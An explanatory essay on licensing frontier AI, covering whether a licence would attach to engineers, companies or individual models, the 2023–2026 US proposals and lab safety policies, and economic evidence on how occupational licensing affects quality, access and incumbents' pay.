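# Licensing AI developers, AI companies or AI models

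## What can a licence to build AI be attached to?

AI licensing is the proposal that governments should require permission before anyone builds or releases the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The idea entered mainstream American policy in 2023, when OpenAI and Microsoft asked for it. Its supporters did not settle who or what should be licensed. A government could license the people who build AI, as it licenses doctors, or the companies that employ them, as it licenses banks. It could also approve each AI model separately, much as it approves each new medicine.

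### Licences and their milder relatives

A licence is government permission to do something that is illegal without it, and the government can withdraw it. In *Our Guild-Ridden Economy* (2015), the economist Morris Kleiner describes occupational licensing, in which the state sets the qualifications for a trade and only licence holders may take pay for the work. A doctor who practises without a licence breaks the law, even if they are skilled.

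Licences for businesses date back at least to 1552, when England's Parliament began to require them for alehouses to curb "abuses and disorders". Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, recounts this history in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024). He explains that a licence shuts out everyone who lacks one and imposes duties on everyone who has one. Publicans' duties extended to how their customers behaved, and many people now want AI companies to have similar duties.

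Certification is weaker than licensing because it marks people as competent but lets others do the same work. Many US states certify car mechanics but do not license them, so an uncertified mechanic can legally fix a car but cannot use the title. Registration is weaker still, because it only requires people to tell the authorities who they are and what they do, without passing a test. For example, a new firm registers when it enters its name and address in a public company register.

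Unlike a licence, liability applies only after somebody has been harmed. A ladder maker needs nobody's permission to sell ladders, but a buyer who falls when a rung breaks can sue. Senator Lindsey Graham used ladders to make this point at a Senate hearing on AI in May 2023 (Justin Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023). Supporters of licensing usually argue that liability isn't enough, because they expect some harms from advanced AI to be so severe that acting only afterwards may be too late (Gregory Smith, *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, 2024). Lawmakers can use both licensing and liability, and most licensed professionals can also be sued.

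A rule's official name is a poor guide to which of these it is. The FCC puts a "certification" seal on devices that emit radio signals, and Wheeler's favourite example is Tickle Me Elmo, a battery-powered toy. The toy had to meet the agency's criteria, so the certification is closer to a licence for a product.

### Four questions for any licence

Every licence has a holder, requirements the holder must meet to get it, conditions that apply afterwards, and ways the holder can lose it. Kleiner describes how licensing boards handle the last three. They screen newcomers, monitor those already in the trade and discipline bad performers, in the worst case by revoking the licence. The table applies these four elements to AI, and its entries combine features of existing licences and of the AI proposals made so far.

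| | A person | A company | A model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds it? | An engineer, researcher or executive | The firm that trains the models | The firm, but for one named model only |
| What must the holder show? | Training, exam results, good character | Sound security, testing and risk management | Evidence that this model is safe enough |
| Which conditions last? | Continuing education, a code of conduct | Audits, incident reports, notice of large training runs | Monitoring in use, a new review after major changes |
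| How can the holder lose it? | A board revokes it for misconduct or incompetence | A regulator withdraws it and the firm must stop | A regulator recalls or restricts that model |

A model cannot legally hold a licence, so "licensing a model" always means giving a company permission that covers one product. The designs differ most in the bottom row. If an engineer loses a licence, the employer can hire another and the project goes on. If a company loses its permit, all its work of that kind stops. That is a strong threat, but a regulator may hesitate to carry it out against a firm with millions of customers. Withdrawing approval from one model is a narrower step, because the company can keep its other products on the market.

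A 1974 field test suggests that licensing businesses may curb fraud more than licensing individual workers. Kleiner reports that the US Federal Trade Commission took television sets with known defects to repairers in three cities. Washington, DC, did not license TV repair, New Orleans licensed individual repairers, and San Francisco licensed repair shops. Researchers found parts fraud, meaning the use of substandard parts, in about half of the repair attempts in both Washington and New Orleans, and in about 20 percent in San Francisco. This is at best weak evidence for AI licensing, because TV repair is very different from AI development and, with only one city for each system, other differences between the cities could explain San Francisco's lower rate.

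### How a frontier model comes about, and who decides

The models at issue are frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. "Highest capability" is hard to define in a statute, so legislators look for a trigger, a measurable fact that brings a model or firm under the rule. They commonly choose training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a pending U.S. House bill, sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, or a hundred trillion trillion.

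Smith divides the making of such a model into three stages. The developer first secures the hardware, thousands of specialised chips in one large cluster, which it may own or rent. It then trains the model, which starts as a structure filled with random numbers and can do nothing useful. The computers run enormous amounts of data through the model and adjust those numbers, called weights, until it can write software or pass a bar exam. In the last stage, deployment, the developer puts the finished model to use.

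A company can deploy a model in several ways. It can keep the weights private and give customers access through an app or a programming interface, and can then still change the model or switch it off. It can publish the weights, as Meta did with its Llama models, which lets anyone download and alter them. A regulator who later withdraws permission for an open-weight model cannot recall the copies. A company can also use a model internally before giving outsiders access, so a rule that applies only from public release misses some of the use.

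Building an AI model may involve more than one company, so a licence could also attach to the data centre. When OpenAI built GPT-4, its staff in San Francisco worked on a supercomputer near Des Moines, Iowa, according to Microsoft's 2023 policy blueprint, *Governing AI*. Microsoft had built the machine, which had more than 10,000 advanced graphics chips, for OpenAI's exclusive use. The blueprint describes a possible scheme in which Microsoft would hold a licence for the facility, and OpenAI would apply for one licence to train a model there and another to release it. A simpler scheme would require a single licence before work begins and impose conditions throughout.

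At an AI developer, the people who train and test a model usually do not decide whether to release it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, assigns the expert judgement to an internal Safety Advisory Group, which recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the outcome. OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* named Zico Kolter, a university computer scientist, as the committee's chair. These documents describe only formal authority. Smith recounts that OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but within days he was back and five of the six board members had lost their seats.

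OpenAI's rival Anthropic wrote comparable rules for itself. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. That version also created the post of Responsible Scaling Officer, and a later version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let staff report breaches to that officer anonymously. But a company can change rules it wrote for itself. Anthropic substantially revised the policy in February 2026 and had reached *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) by July. A licence could turn such promises into conditions that the company cannot change alone.

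The case for each design depends on which of these decisions creates the danger. If the danger comes from individuals, such as an engineer who skips a test or an executive who hides a warning, a personal licence gives them something to lose and perhaps a reason to refuse an order. That safeguard is weaker if the company's leaders can overrule a licensed engineer, which is a reason to license the company, since it sets the budget, security and deadline. Model approval addresses the risk that even a careful company can produce a dangerous model without knowing it. Microsoft acknowledged that, despite rigorous testing, it had sometimes learned the outer limits of what a model could do only through controlled releases to users. However, approval at release would not prevent the case Smith describes, in which a foreign state steals a model from a poorly secured cluster during training, before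 any regulator has examined it.

### The proposals of 2023

Altman brought licensing to wide attention on 16 May 2023, as a witness before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. When Senator John Kennedy asked for specific reforms, Altman proposed a new regulator that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence, according to Hendrix's transcript. He also proposed safety tests that a model must pass before deployment, and audits by independent experts. The word "effort" could mean a company, a project or a model. Altman told the senators that the licence was meant for much more powerful future systems, and that the models of the time did not need it.

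Senator Graham also blurred the distinction between licensing models and licensing companies. Graham asked whether "these tools you're creating" should be licensed, which is a question about models, and compared them to nuclear power plants, which need a licence from a federal commission. A few minutes later Graham praised the licence as an incentive because losing it could put the maker out of business, which is much truer of a company's licence than of a model's.

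The other two witnesses were clearer about what they wanted to regulate. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, wanted a form of model approval similar to the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines. The developer of a product for a hundred million people would have to make a case that its benefits outweigh its harms, and an agency could recall it later. Christina Montgomery of IBM preferred to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself, though she conceded, when Graham pressed her, that some tools might need a licence.

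Senator Jon Ossoff pointed out that any such law would have to define what it covers. Altman replied that a compute threshold would be the easiest trigger, though it would have to change as methods improved. He thought a list of dangerous capabilities, which might include the ability to help create novel biological agents, would be harder to write but more accurate.

Nine days later Microsoft published its blueprint, which endorsed Altman's call and went further. It proposed licences to develop or deploy "highly capable" models, with advance notice of large training runs, risk assessments, and internal and external testing. It also proposed licences for the data centres where such models run, whose operators would have to check who their customers were, as banks do. The conditions combine duties suited to a company with tests of a particular model. Microsoft was itself a large data-centre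 operator, so it was also proposing rules for its own business.

Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023) reported that Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the hearing, announced a framework for legislation on 8 September 2023, and that Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of the year. Under the heading of a "licensing regime", the one-page text from the Office of Senator Blumenthal would first require companies to register with an independent oversight body and to register information about their models. The licence would depend on whether the developer maintained programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting. In substance this is a company permit with a register of models attached. A separate part of the framework would let people who suffer harm sue.

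CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also switched between licensing software and licensing firms. It quoted its director on the possible need "to license AI software" and discussed how to license firms in the next sentence. Two years later, the senators changed what they wanted to regulate. Their 2025 bill would require developers to put each model trained with more than 10^26 operations through a federal evaluation programme, with a fine of $1 million for every day a model operates without clearance, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). Altman, the head of OpenAI, had also changed his emphasis. When he returned to the Senate in May 2025, he stressed that ill-considered rules must not slow American AI down, Fortune (2025) reported.

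Legislators now face a practical choice about who or what should hold a licence. The FRONTIER Act, announced on 23 July 2026 in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Representative Obernolte, 2026), puts most of its duties on companies. Official restrictions on Anthropic's models the same year controlled individual models instead. A law aimed at the wrong holder could burden a whole industry without regulating whoever makes the dangerous decision.

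## Does licensing people improve the quality of their work?

Governments usually justify licensing individuals by arguing that customers get better and safer work when the law keeps out the worst practitioners. Proposals to license AI engineers rely on much the same claim, which economists have tested in many other occupations. *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2020) reports that licensing laws cover nearly 30 percent of American workers and that more than 1,100 occupations need a licence in at least one state. Most of the studies it reviews find that stricter licensing does not improve quality. Among the exceptions, the most striking concerns deaths in childbirth.

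### Why a market might need a minimum standard

The economic argument for licensing starts with used cars. George Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed that a market can collapse when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. ("Lemon" is American slang for a bad car.)

In Akerlof's example, the quality of cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2. With prices in thousands of dollars, an owner will sell at any price at or above the car's quality, and a buyer values a car at one and a half times its quality. The owner of a car of quality 1 will accept $1,000 and a buyer will pay up to $1,500, so both would gain from a sale. The same is true of every other car.

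But buyers cannot tell the cars apart. They know only the average quality of the cars on sale, which depends on the price. At $1,000, only the owners of cars of quality 1 or below want to sell, so the average quality is 0.5. A car of that quality is worth $750 to a buyer, so nobody will pay $1,000. If the price falls to $600, owners withdraw the better cars, the average quality falls to 0.3 and buyers will pay only $450. At any price *p*, the average quality is *p*/2, and buyers value a car of that quality at 1.5 × *p*/2, or 0.75*p*. That is less than *p*, so nobody buys a car.

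Akerlof listed several institutions that counteract this problem, including guarantees, brand names and the licensing of doctors, lawyers and barbers. In 1979 the economist Hayne Leland examined licensing as a minimum standard of quality and found that it makes people better off in a number of cases. Akerlof's example can illustrate why if the cars are replaced with 100 practitioners of a trade, whose quality also runs evenly from 0 to 2. Better practitioners have better-paid alternatives, so a practitioner of quality 1.2 will not work for less than $1,200. As with the cars, customers know only the average quality, and without a minimum standard nobody gets any work.

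Now suppose the state bars everyone below quality 1. The 50 who remain have an average quality of 1.5, and customers will pay up to 1.5 × 1.5 thousand dollars, or $2,250. Even the best practitioner, who wants $2,000, accepts that fee, so all 50 find work.

The rule prevents 50 people from doing cheap work that would have been worth more to customers than it cost to provide. If customers could see quality for themselves, all 100 people would work, and the total gain (the value of the work to customers, minus the least that practitioners would accept for it) would be $50,000. The table shows how much of that gain remains under different minimum standards, if there are enough customers to bid the fee up to the most they are willing to pay.

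| Lowest quality allowed | Practitioners at work | Fee | Total gain | Gain of a practitioner of quality 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 0 | none | $0 | $0 |
| 0.67 | 67 | $2,000 | $44,400 | $200 |
| 1 | 50 | $2,250 | $37,500 | $450 |
| 1.5 | 25 | $2,625 | $21,900 | $825 |

The best minimum in this example is two-thirds. A lower minimum lets in weak practitioners, who reduce the average quality so much that the best ones leave, while a higher minimum shuts out people whose work is worthwhile. But practitioners who are sure to pass would prefer a higher standard. Someone of quality 1.8 earns about four times as much above their minimum fee when the standard is 1.5 as when it is two-thirds, although the total gain is half as large. In most real markets, they would also want a higher standard because customers pay more when practitioners are scarce. Leland concluded that a profession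 that sets its own standard will probably set it too high.

Even where licensing helps, it may not be the best remedy. According to the blog Healthcare Economist, Leland thought certification would probably do better, since customers could still hire somebody cheaper. In a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, Michael Metzger changed Leland's assumption about what practitioners could earn elsewhere and found that a minimum standard may or may not be worth having. The theory therefore cannot show whether any particular licence does good.

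### How bad was the alternative?

The strongest evidence that a licence can save lives comes from the licensing of American midwives in the early twentieth century. Most women then gave birth at home, where one doctor or midwife was solely responsible for mother and baby. About 650 mothers died for every 100,000 live births. The leading cause was puerperal fever, a bacterial infection that doctors and midwives could carry from patient to patient on their hands and clothes.

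*Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) found that licensing midwives reduced maternal mortality in the United States by 7 to 8 percent, or roughly 44 deaths per 100,000 births. Illinois became the first state to regulate midwives in 1877, and 22 states began to require a licence at different times between 1900 and 1940. Using 1,296 annual state records, the paper compared the change in maternal deaths when a state's law took effect with the change in states whose rules had stayed the same. Midwives attended perhaps 40 percent of births before the First World War. If that share stayed the same after the laws passed, the death rate among midwives' own patients fell by about 18 percent.

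Anderson and colleagues found little sign that states with licensing laws were improving public health in other ways at the same time, which could also have reduced maternal deaths. Deaths from tuberculosis, malaria and influenza did not fall when states introduced the laws. Nor did deaths from tetanus or from bacterial infections unrelated to childbirth, which should have fallen if medical hygiene was improving generally. Maternal deaths had not begun to fall in the years before a law. They also found no sign that attendants were hiding maternal deaths by recording them under another cause, such as kidney inflammation. A separate analysis of 539 towns and cities produced a similar but less certain estimate of 6.7 percent.

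Even undemanding laws seem to have cut maternal deaths by about 5 percent. In eight of the 18 states with usable data, an applicant could qualify with basic instruction from a public health nurse or county health officer. Mississippi set no exam and judged midwives on their character, cleanliness, intelligence and "reputation for calling a doctor" in difficult cases. States that required graduation from a midwifery school may have done better, but the estimates are too imprecise to be sure. The benefit was larger in states with a large Black population, whose mothers relied more on midwives, and in cities, where officials enforced the rules more strictly.

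It is hard to tell how much of this came from the licence and how much from the training. A programme that taught midwives to wash their hands and when to send for a doctor might have saved many of the same lives without banning anyone from practising. Anderson and colleagues cite research on rural Norway, where a 10 percent increase in the number of trained midwives was associated with a 13 percent fall in maternal mortality. They also cite a programme in Zambia that taught traditional birth attendants about cleanliness, resuscitation and complications, after which fewer newborns died. But a state may struggle to get every practitioner to attend training if they can practise without it.

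Later studies of health care have mostly found no such benefit, but they usually examine a different change, in which a state tightens the rules for people who already need a licence. In a 2000 study, Kleiner and another economist, Robert Kudrle, compared the teeth of new US Air Force recruits. Anderson and colleagues report that recruits who had grown up in the states with the strictest rules for dentists had no healthier teeth than the others, although basic dental work cost more in those states. This is quite a thorough test, because recruits' teeth reflect the dental visits they never made as well as those they did. An earlier study of naval recruits also found little evidence of a benefit.

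Results for nurses are similar. Nurse practitioners have advanced training and can treat patients themselves, but some states do not let them prescribe controlled medicines. A 2016 study by Kleiner and others found no link between these bans and infant mortality, though check-ups for healthy children cost more where the bans applied. Infant mortality is a blunt measure of the bans' effects, since few infant deaths can depend on which nurses may prescribe a strong painkiller. A 2017 study of certified nurse-midwives used outcomes more closely related to their work. Some states require these midwives to work under a doctor's supervision, and the study found no effect on birth weight, length of pregnancy or injuries during birth, although caesarean sections became more likely.

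The two groups of findings can be reconciled, because early midwifery laws applied to a trade in which many people had no formal training, while the modern rules add one more restriction on people who have had years of it. Anderson and colleagues warn that a small change to an existing system may have a quite different effect from licensing a trade for the first time. AI engineers would also be licensed for the first time, but most of them would already be highly trained.

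### Does the test pick the right people?

A licence can keep out bad practitioners only if its requirements identify them. Economists have studied this closely for public school teachers, because American states set different requirements and have often changed them.

By 1999, 41 states required new teachers to pass a standardised test. Angrist and Guryan (2007), in *Does teacher testing raise teacher quality?*, describe three effects such a test can have. It gives schools information that helps them avoid some weak applicants. It also discourages some applicants, possibly the strongest, who have good alternatives and would rather not spend time on an exam. And because no test is perfectly accurate, it disqualifies some people whom schools would have been right to hire. Angrist and Guryan suspected that this last problem was serious, because the main subject test strongly favoured graduates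 of education schools, even though those students were academically weak.

Angrist and Guryan used national surveys, each covering almost 5,000 school districts, to estimate the overall effect of requiring teachers to pass a test. The share of states with this requirement rose from 53 to 80 percent between the 1987–88 and 1999–2000 school years. The researchers judged teachers by how selective their colleges were and whether they taught a subject they had studied, and found no evidence that testing improved either. The share of new teachers who were Hispanic fell, perhaps because Hispanic applicants were less likely to pass. Some districts told the researchers that they might waive the test when teachers were scarce, so the requirement could be weaker in practice than on paper.

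Angrist and Guryan cite a study suggesting that, among doctors who emigrated to Israel, those who obtained an Israeli medical licence had lower earning potential than those who did not. If earning potential is a fair guide to ability, licensing may have excluded some of the better doctors there too.

However, an unchanged average can hide an improvement among the worst practitioners, which is what a minimum standard is meant to achieve. *The Effect of Occupational Licensing Stringency on the Teacher Quality Distribution* (Larsen, Ju and colleagues, 2020) shows how this can happen. Stricter requirements make it harder to become a teacher. Weak candidates drop out because they struggle to meet them, and strong ones because they can earn more elsewhere. If similar numbers leave from each end, the average stays the same.

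The researchers scored 37 kinds of state requirement for the years 1991 to 2007 and matched them to a survey of 26,280 teachers. They measured a teacher's quality by the average entrance-test score of students at the teacher's college. Among secondary school teachers, a one-standard-deviation increase in strictness raised quality at the 10th percentile by 0.14 standard deviations. Neither the average nor the top of the range changed significantly. In the states that made their rules stricter, the average also rose, but by less than the 10th percentile did. The researchers found no effect among primary school teachers.

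The improvement came from rules that required future teachers to take academic courses in subjects such as mathematics, English and science. Tests, courses in teaching methods and background checks had no robust effect, which is consistent with Angrist and Guryan's findings on tests. Larsen and colleagues also cite studies of lawyers and financial advisers in which regulation raised quality at the bottom of the range.

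The weakness of this evidence is its measure of quality. A teacher from a selective college is not necessarily good at teaching, and Larsen and colleagues acknowledge that research on the link between teachers' academic ability and pupils' results is mixed. An earlier version, Larsen (2015), *Occupational Licensing and Quality*, also used student outcomes, and according to Farronato and colleagues it found that the benefits went mainly to high-income areas. The 2020 paper replaced that version and relies on college selectivity alone. So licensing probably removed some of the least academically able teachers, but it is much less clear that children learned more as a result.

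### Can customers judge for themselves?

Unlike Akerlof's buyers, who knew nothing about an individual car, people who hire a plumber today can often read previous customers' reviews. The more they learn from reviews, the less a licence adds. Farronato and colleagues tested this on a large American website where people request home repairs and professionals reply with quotes, using data on more than a million requests over at least eight months.

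The site displayed a badge beside the name of any professional whose licence it had checked. The check typically took about six days, and the company's staff said the length of the delay had nothing to do with the professional. The researchers could therefore compare the same person's chances of being hired just before and just after the badge appeared. The badge made no detectable difference to those chances, but a professional's first customer review produced an immediate jump. In a separate national survey of people who had recently paid for home improvements, fewer than 1 percent named licensing among their top three reasons for choosing someone.

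Customers may ignore the badge because they assume everyone has a licence, but a licensing law might still improve the work of the whole trade. The researchers therefore also compared states and occupations with stricter and looser rules. Much of their information about the rules came from the Institute for Justice, a law firm that campaigns and sues against occupational licensing. Its views matter less here because it was listing legal requirements, such as fees, exams and years of experience, which others can check.

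Licensing rules differ widely between states. A plumber in Rhode Island had to be at least 22, pay $737, pass two exams and have five years' experience, while a painting contractor in Massachusetts only had to pay $250. Under stricter rules, customers received slightly fewer quotes and paid about 3 percent more, but they were no more likely to leave a five-star review or use the site again. The published version of the study, by Farronato and colleagues (2024), reached the same conclusion and found some evidence that customers treat reviews and licences as substitutes. Older studies of electricians and building contractors also found no improvement in quality under stricter rules, or even a decline.

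However, customers can be satisfied with bad work. Farronato and colleagues give the example of a roofer who ignores basic safety measures. The customer may discover the fault only years later, when it is too late to write a review. Reviews are therefore a poor guide to hidden faults such as unsafe wiring, though they are a good guide to whether a worker was punctual and tidy.

Reputation can badly mislead people when they cannot see the cause of harm, as it did with childbirth in 1900. Middle- and upper-class American women increasingly chose doctors over midwives, believing them more competent. But studies from the time, cited by Anderson and colleagues, found that mothers attended by doctors died at higher rates than those attended by trained midwives. Doctors used forceps too readily and were more likely to have come from a patient with an infectious disease. A mother could hardly have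 learned of the difference from her neighbours, since most births went well whoever attended them.

### Who goes without?

A licence can improve the work of those who hold it and still leave the public worse off, if some people can no longer find or afford a practitioner. They may then do the job themselves or hire someone worse. Larsen and colleagues cite two studies which found that stricter educational requirements in child care improved the care that children received, but also raised prices, so that fewer children received it. A researcher who inspected only the remaining nurseries would judge the policy a success without counting the children who lost places. The effect on those children depends on who cared for them instead.

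Advocates of deregulation emphasise this problem. The Reason Foundation's *Occupational licensing undermines some of the value of technological innovation* summarises research on another home-services website. Customers were 25 percent less likely to find at least one person legally allowed to do a task if it required a licence. When New Jersey began to license swimming-pool contractors, that likelihood fell by 16 percent. The Reason Foundation is a libertarian think tank with a long-standing interest in the question. The figures measure only whether customers found someone, so they would not show whether the work improved.

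The Archbridge Institute, another think tank, found that tougher tests for teachers reduced the number of people who enrolled in and completed teacher training, and that states issued fewer new licences. Reports of teacher shortages then increased. The institute found little evidence that students did better, though it accepts that higher standards may improve the quality of teachers. In nursing, Farronato and colleagues cite two studies which found that people could get care more easily when states let nurses work more independently of doctors.

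The midwifery result is more convincing because it takes this problem into account. Anderson and colleagues counted maternal deaths in the whole state, so the fall of 7 to 8 percent is net of any deaths among women who could no longer find or afford a midwife. The study of Air Force recruits has the same advantage, and it found no benefit. Research that covers only customers who hired someone, as the website ratings do, can miss the people whom a licence leaves unserved.

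### Disasters that harm outsiders

Supporters of AI licensing worry most about severe harm to people who never chose to deal with an AI company. Research on midwives, teachers and plumbers provides very little evidence about whether licensing prevents such harm.

One reason is that rare events provide little data. Anderson and colleagues could detect a 7 percent change because many mothers died every year, in every state. Suppose instead that some kind of disaster happens on average once a decade, and that a licence would halve the risk. Over 20 years, there would be two disasters on average without the licence and one with it. If disasters strike independently of each other, the chance of seeing none in that time is about 14 percent without the licence and about 37 percent with it. Twenty years without a disaster would therefore be only weak evidence that the licence worked. Farronato and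 colleagues similarly note that they might not detect "extremely rare but costly mistakes" in their own data, even with over a million requests.

The other reason is that most of this research measures what happens to customers, using things like star ratings, dental health and the quality of a school's teachers. These measures leave out harm to other people, such as a neighbour whose house burns down because of an electrician's bad work next door. Akerlof's argument does not cover the neighbour either, because it concerns buyers who cannot judge what they are paying for. A buyer who knows how risky a job is may still accept it if somebody else will bear most of the damage. This risk to others is a separate argument for licensing, and it could hold even in a trade where every customer is well informed and content.

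The disappointing results for home repairs are therefore weak evidence against a licence meant to prevent catastrophes, but the success of the midwifery laws doesn't do much to support one either. Deaths in childbirth were common and usually followed within weeks of the birth, so doctors and officials could learn from many cases what made a delivery dangerous. By the time most states began to license midwives, doctors and officials knew that clean hands and calling a doctor early saved lives, and could make midwives learn both. A board that licensed people to prevent a disaster that had never happened would have far less evidence to help it decide what to put in the exam.

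## Who gains when a licence restricts entry to an occupation?

Licensing boards usually turn to people who already do the work to write the exam, because they know the work best. But these people also have a financial interest in a hard exam, since their pay tends to rise when fewer newcomers pass. Critics of licensing think this conflict of interest explains why so many occupations have licences and why the requirements are often so strict.

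### How a licence raises pay

Suppose a town doesn't require electricians to have a licence. At $40 an hour, 80 people are willing to do the work and customers want to hire 80. For every dollar the rate rises, two more people would take up the trade and customers would hire two fewer. Any rate above $40 would leave some electricians without work, so competition keeps the rate at $40.

Now suppose the town issues only 60 licences, and they go to the people willing to work for the least. Customers bid the hourly rate up to $50, at which they want only 60 electricians. For each hour they all work, the licence holders together earn $600 more. Customers lose $700, made up of that $600 and $100 in lost benefit from work they would have bought at the old rate. The 20 people shut out of the trade together lose $100. The town as a whole is $200 worse off.

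Most real licences limit numbers indirectly, by making people train and pass exams. Suppose the town requires a course whose cost, spread over a career, comes to $20 for every hour worked. Fewer people now find the trade worthwhile. As older electricians retire and fewer newcomers replace them, the rate gradually climbs until it again settles at $50 with 60 electricians. A newcomer keeps only $30 after paying for the course, less than electricians earned before, while an established electrician who never had to take it keeps the full $50.

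This is why people already in a trade may favour strict rules with an exemption for themselves, known as a grandfather clause. The example assumes that the course doesn't improve anyone's work. If it did, customers would be willing to pay more for an electrician, and everyone might gain.

Unions also raise their members' pay, but Kleiner points out that the money comes from profit that would have gone to shareholders, whereas licensing takes it from customers through higher prices. Unions narrow the differences in pay between workers, which licensing doesn't appear to do.

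### Why legislators agree to it

If the hourly rate rises by $10, an electrician who works 1,500 hours a year earns $15,000 more, and a household that hires an electrician for five hours a year pays $50 more. The electrician has good reason to join an association, write to legislators and attend hearings, while the household may never hear about the bill.

In *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), the economist Milton Friedman observed that the pressure to license a trade almost always comes from its own members and rarely from dissatisfied customers. His most important example was medicine. He argued that the American Medical Association had kept down the number of doctors by influencing which medical schools won approval, and concluded that even doctors should not need a licence.

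The economist George Stigler turned the argument into a general theory in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He thought that industries usually seek regulation themselves, and that it mainly serves their interests from the start, rather than beginning as protection for the public and being captured later. A government can give an industry subsidies, keep out its competitors, hold back substitutes for its products or fix its prices. In return, the industry can offer politicians votes and money. Licensing is especially useful to a trade with thousands of members, because they could hardly enforce a private agreement to limit their numbers.

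American history gives the theory some support. In a study of licensing laws from 1870 to 2020, described in CLEAR's *New NBER paper*, Kleiner and his colleagues found that a state was significantly more likely to license an occupation once people in that occupation had set up a state professional association. More populous states also license more occupations. This could be because larger professions are better at lobbying, or because larger states can spread the cost of running a licensing board over more people.

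Organised occupations do not always win the licensing they seek. Kleiner reports that during the 2012–13 legislative sessions, the governors of Iowa and Indiana vetoed licensing bills passed by legislatures that their own parties controlled. Mike Pence, then governor of Indiana, refused to license diabetes counsellors, anaesthesiologist assistants and dietitians.

A licensed occupation can also use its licence to limit competition from related occupations. In some places, for example, dental hygienists cannot open their own offices because the law reserves certain tasks for dentists. Such a rule may protect patients, but it also protects dentists from cheaper competitors.

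### Measuring the gains and losses

*A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2022) is the most complete attempt to add up the costs and benefits of licensing. It covers occupations that some states license and others do not. For example, opticians who dispense glasses need a licence in 21 states, and dental assistants need one in Minnesota but not in neighbouring Wisconsin.

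State licensing rules are hard to catalogue because their definitions of occupations rarely match those in official statistics. Kleiner and Soltas therefore used a government survey of 624,723 workers from 2015 to 2018 to calculate the share of workers in each occupation and state who said they held a licence. They compared each occupation with the same one in other states, and with other occupations in the same state. This removes differences that affect a whole state, such as high wages in New York, or a whole occupation, such as high wages for engineers.

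The table shows their estimates of what happens when a state goes from licensing nobody in an occupation to licensing everybody. The last column gives the range from five other versions of the analysis, which they ran as a check.

| Effect of licensing an occupation | Main estimate | Range in five checks |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly wage | +15% | +12% to +17% |
| Weekly hours per worker | +3% | +2% to +3% |
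| Number of workers | −29% | −8% to −32% |
| Years of schooling | +0.4 | +0.3 to +0.5 |
| Delay before young workers enter | 1.1 years | 0.6 to 1.2 years |

The estimated fall in the number of workers is the least robust result. It shrank to 8 percent and was not statistically significant when the comparison was limited to similar occupations within a state.

The workers lost from licensed occupations are mostly young or likely to change jobs. Employment fell by about 48 percent among people aged 25 or under and by 51 percent in the demographic groups that change occupation most often. It hardly fell in the groups that change least. A long training course makes more sense for someone who expects to stay in the occupation for decades.

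Kleiner and Soltas then judged whether workers and customers were better or worse off overall. For workers, they looked at how many people chose the occupation. If higher pay more than made up for the burden of qualifying, more people would enter. Fewer did, which implies that the licence made the job less attractive. For customers, they looked at total spending. If customers thought the improvement in the work outweighed the rise in price, they would buy more and spend more in total. Spending appeared to fall slightly, though this estimate is imprecise.

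On these measures, licensing reduced the total benefit that workers and customers got from an occupation by about 12 percent. Workers bore about 70 percent of the loss and customers about 30 percent. Higher wages made up for only about 60 percent of what workers gave up to qualify, which was mostly time. Customers valued licensed work more highly, but only enough to offset about 80 percent of the price increase. The customers' loss was small enough that it could be due to chance. The workers' share of the loss ranged from 37 to 85 percent under other plausible assumptions about how easily workers can change occupations and customers can find substitutes.

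Kleiner and Soltas explain why workers lobby for a policy that makes workers worse off. If a law exempts the people already in an occupation, the cost of qualifying falls on those who enter later. The newcomers in the electricians' town also bear this cost. They earn more per hour than electricians used to, but the increase isn't enough to pay for the course.

Kleiner and Soltas left out occupations that every state licenses, such as medicine and law, so these results do not show that every licence is harmful. They found that customers valued a licence more in occupations that more states license. If that pattern extends to occupations licensed everywhere, licensing doctors and lawyers probably does more good than harm. The finding also counts against the view that licences reflect only lobbying.

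Their method also leaves out harm to third parties, because it relies on what customers are willing to pay. They calculate that their conclusion would reverse only if preventing such harm were worth roughly as much as the benefit to customers. They think that is implausible for the occupations they studied, but admit there is little evidence either way.

### Who sits on the boards

Legislatures usually leave the details of a licence to a board. Allensworth's *Foxes at the Henhouse* (2017) examined the membership set by law for all 1,790 American licensing boards and found that people who hold the board's own licence control nearly all of them. According to the libertarian Cato Institute, the law requires roughly 85 percent of boards to have a majority of active licence holders. Some boards, particularly in cosmetology, also reserve seats for school owners, who earn fees from the training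 the board requires.

Many licensing boards have a few seats for members of the public. According to the Pacific Legal Foundation's *Choosing the Gatekeepers*, professionals can usually outvote these members easily, and the public seats can stay empty for years. The foundation, which campaigns against licensing rules, looked at boards for 17 occupations and found that in 23 states a trade association effectively controlled some of the nominations to at least one board.

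Rebecca Allensworth, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, attended licensing board meetings and conducted nearly 200 interviews for her book *The Licensing Racket* (2025). *The Licensing Racket* argues that boards are too strict with outsiders and too lenient with their own members. Publishers Weekly's review describes a hair braider in Tennessee who was fined thousands of dollars and frequently raided. Yet when Tennessee's medical board had evidence of sexual misconduct by doctors, it let two-thirds of them keep their licences, according to a Cato Institute review. A similar share kept their licences after fraud or reckless prescribing.

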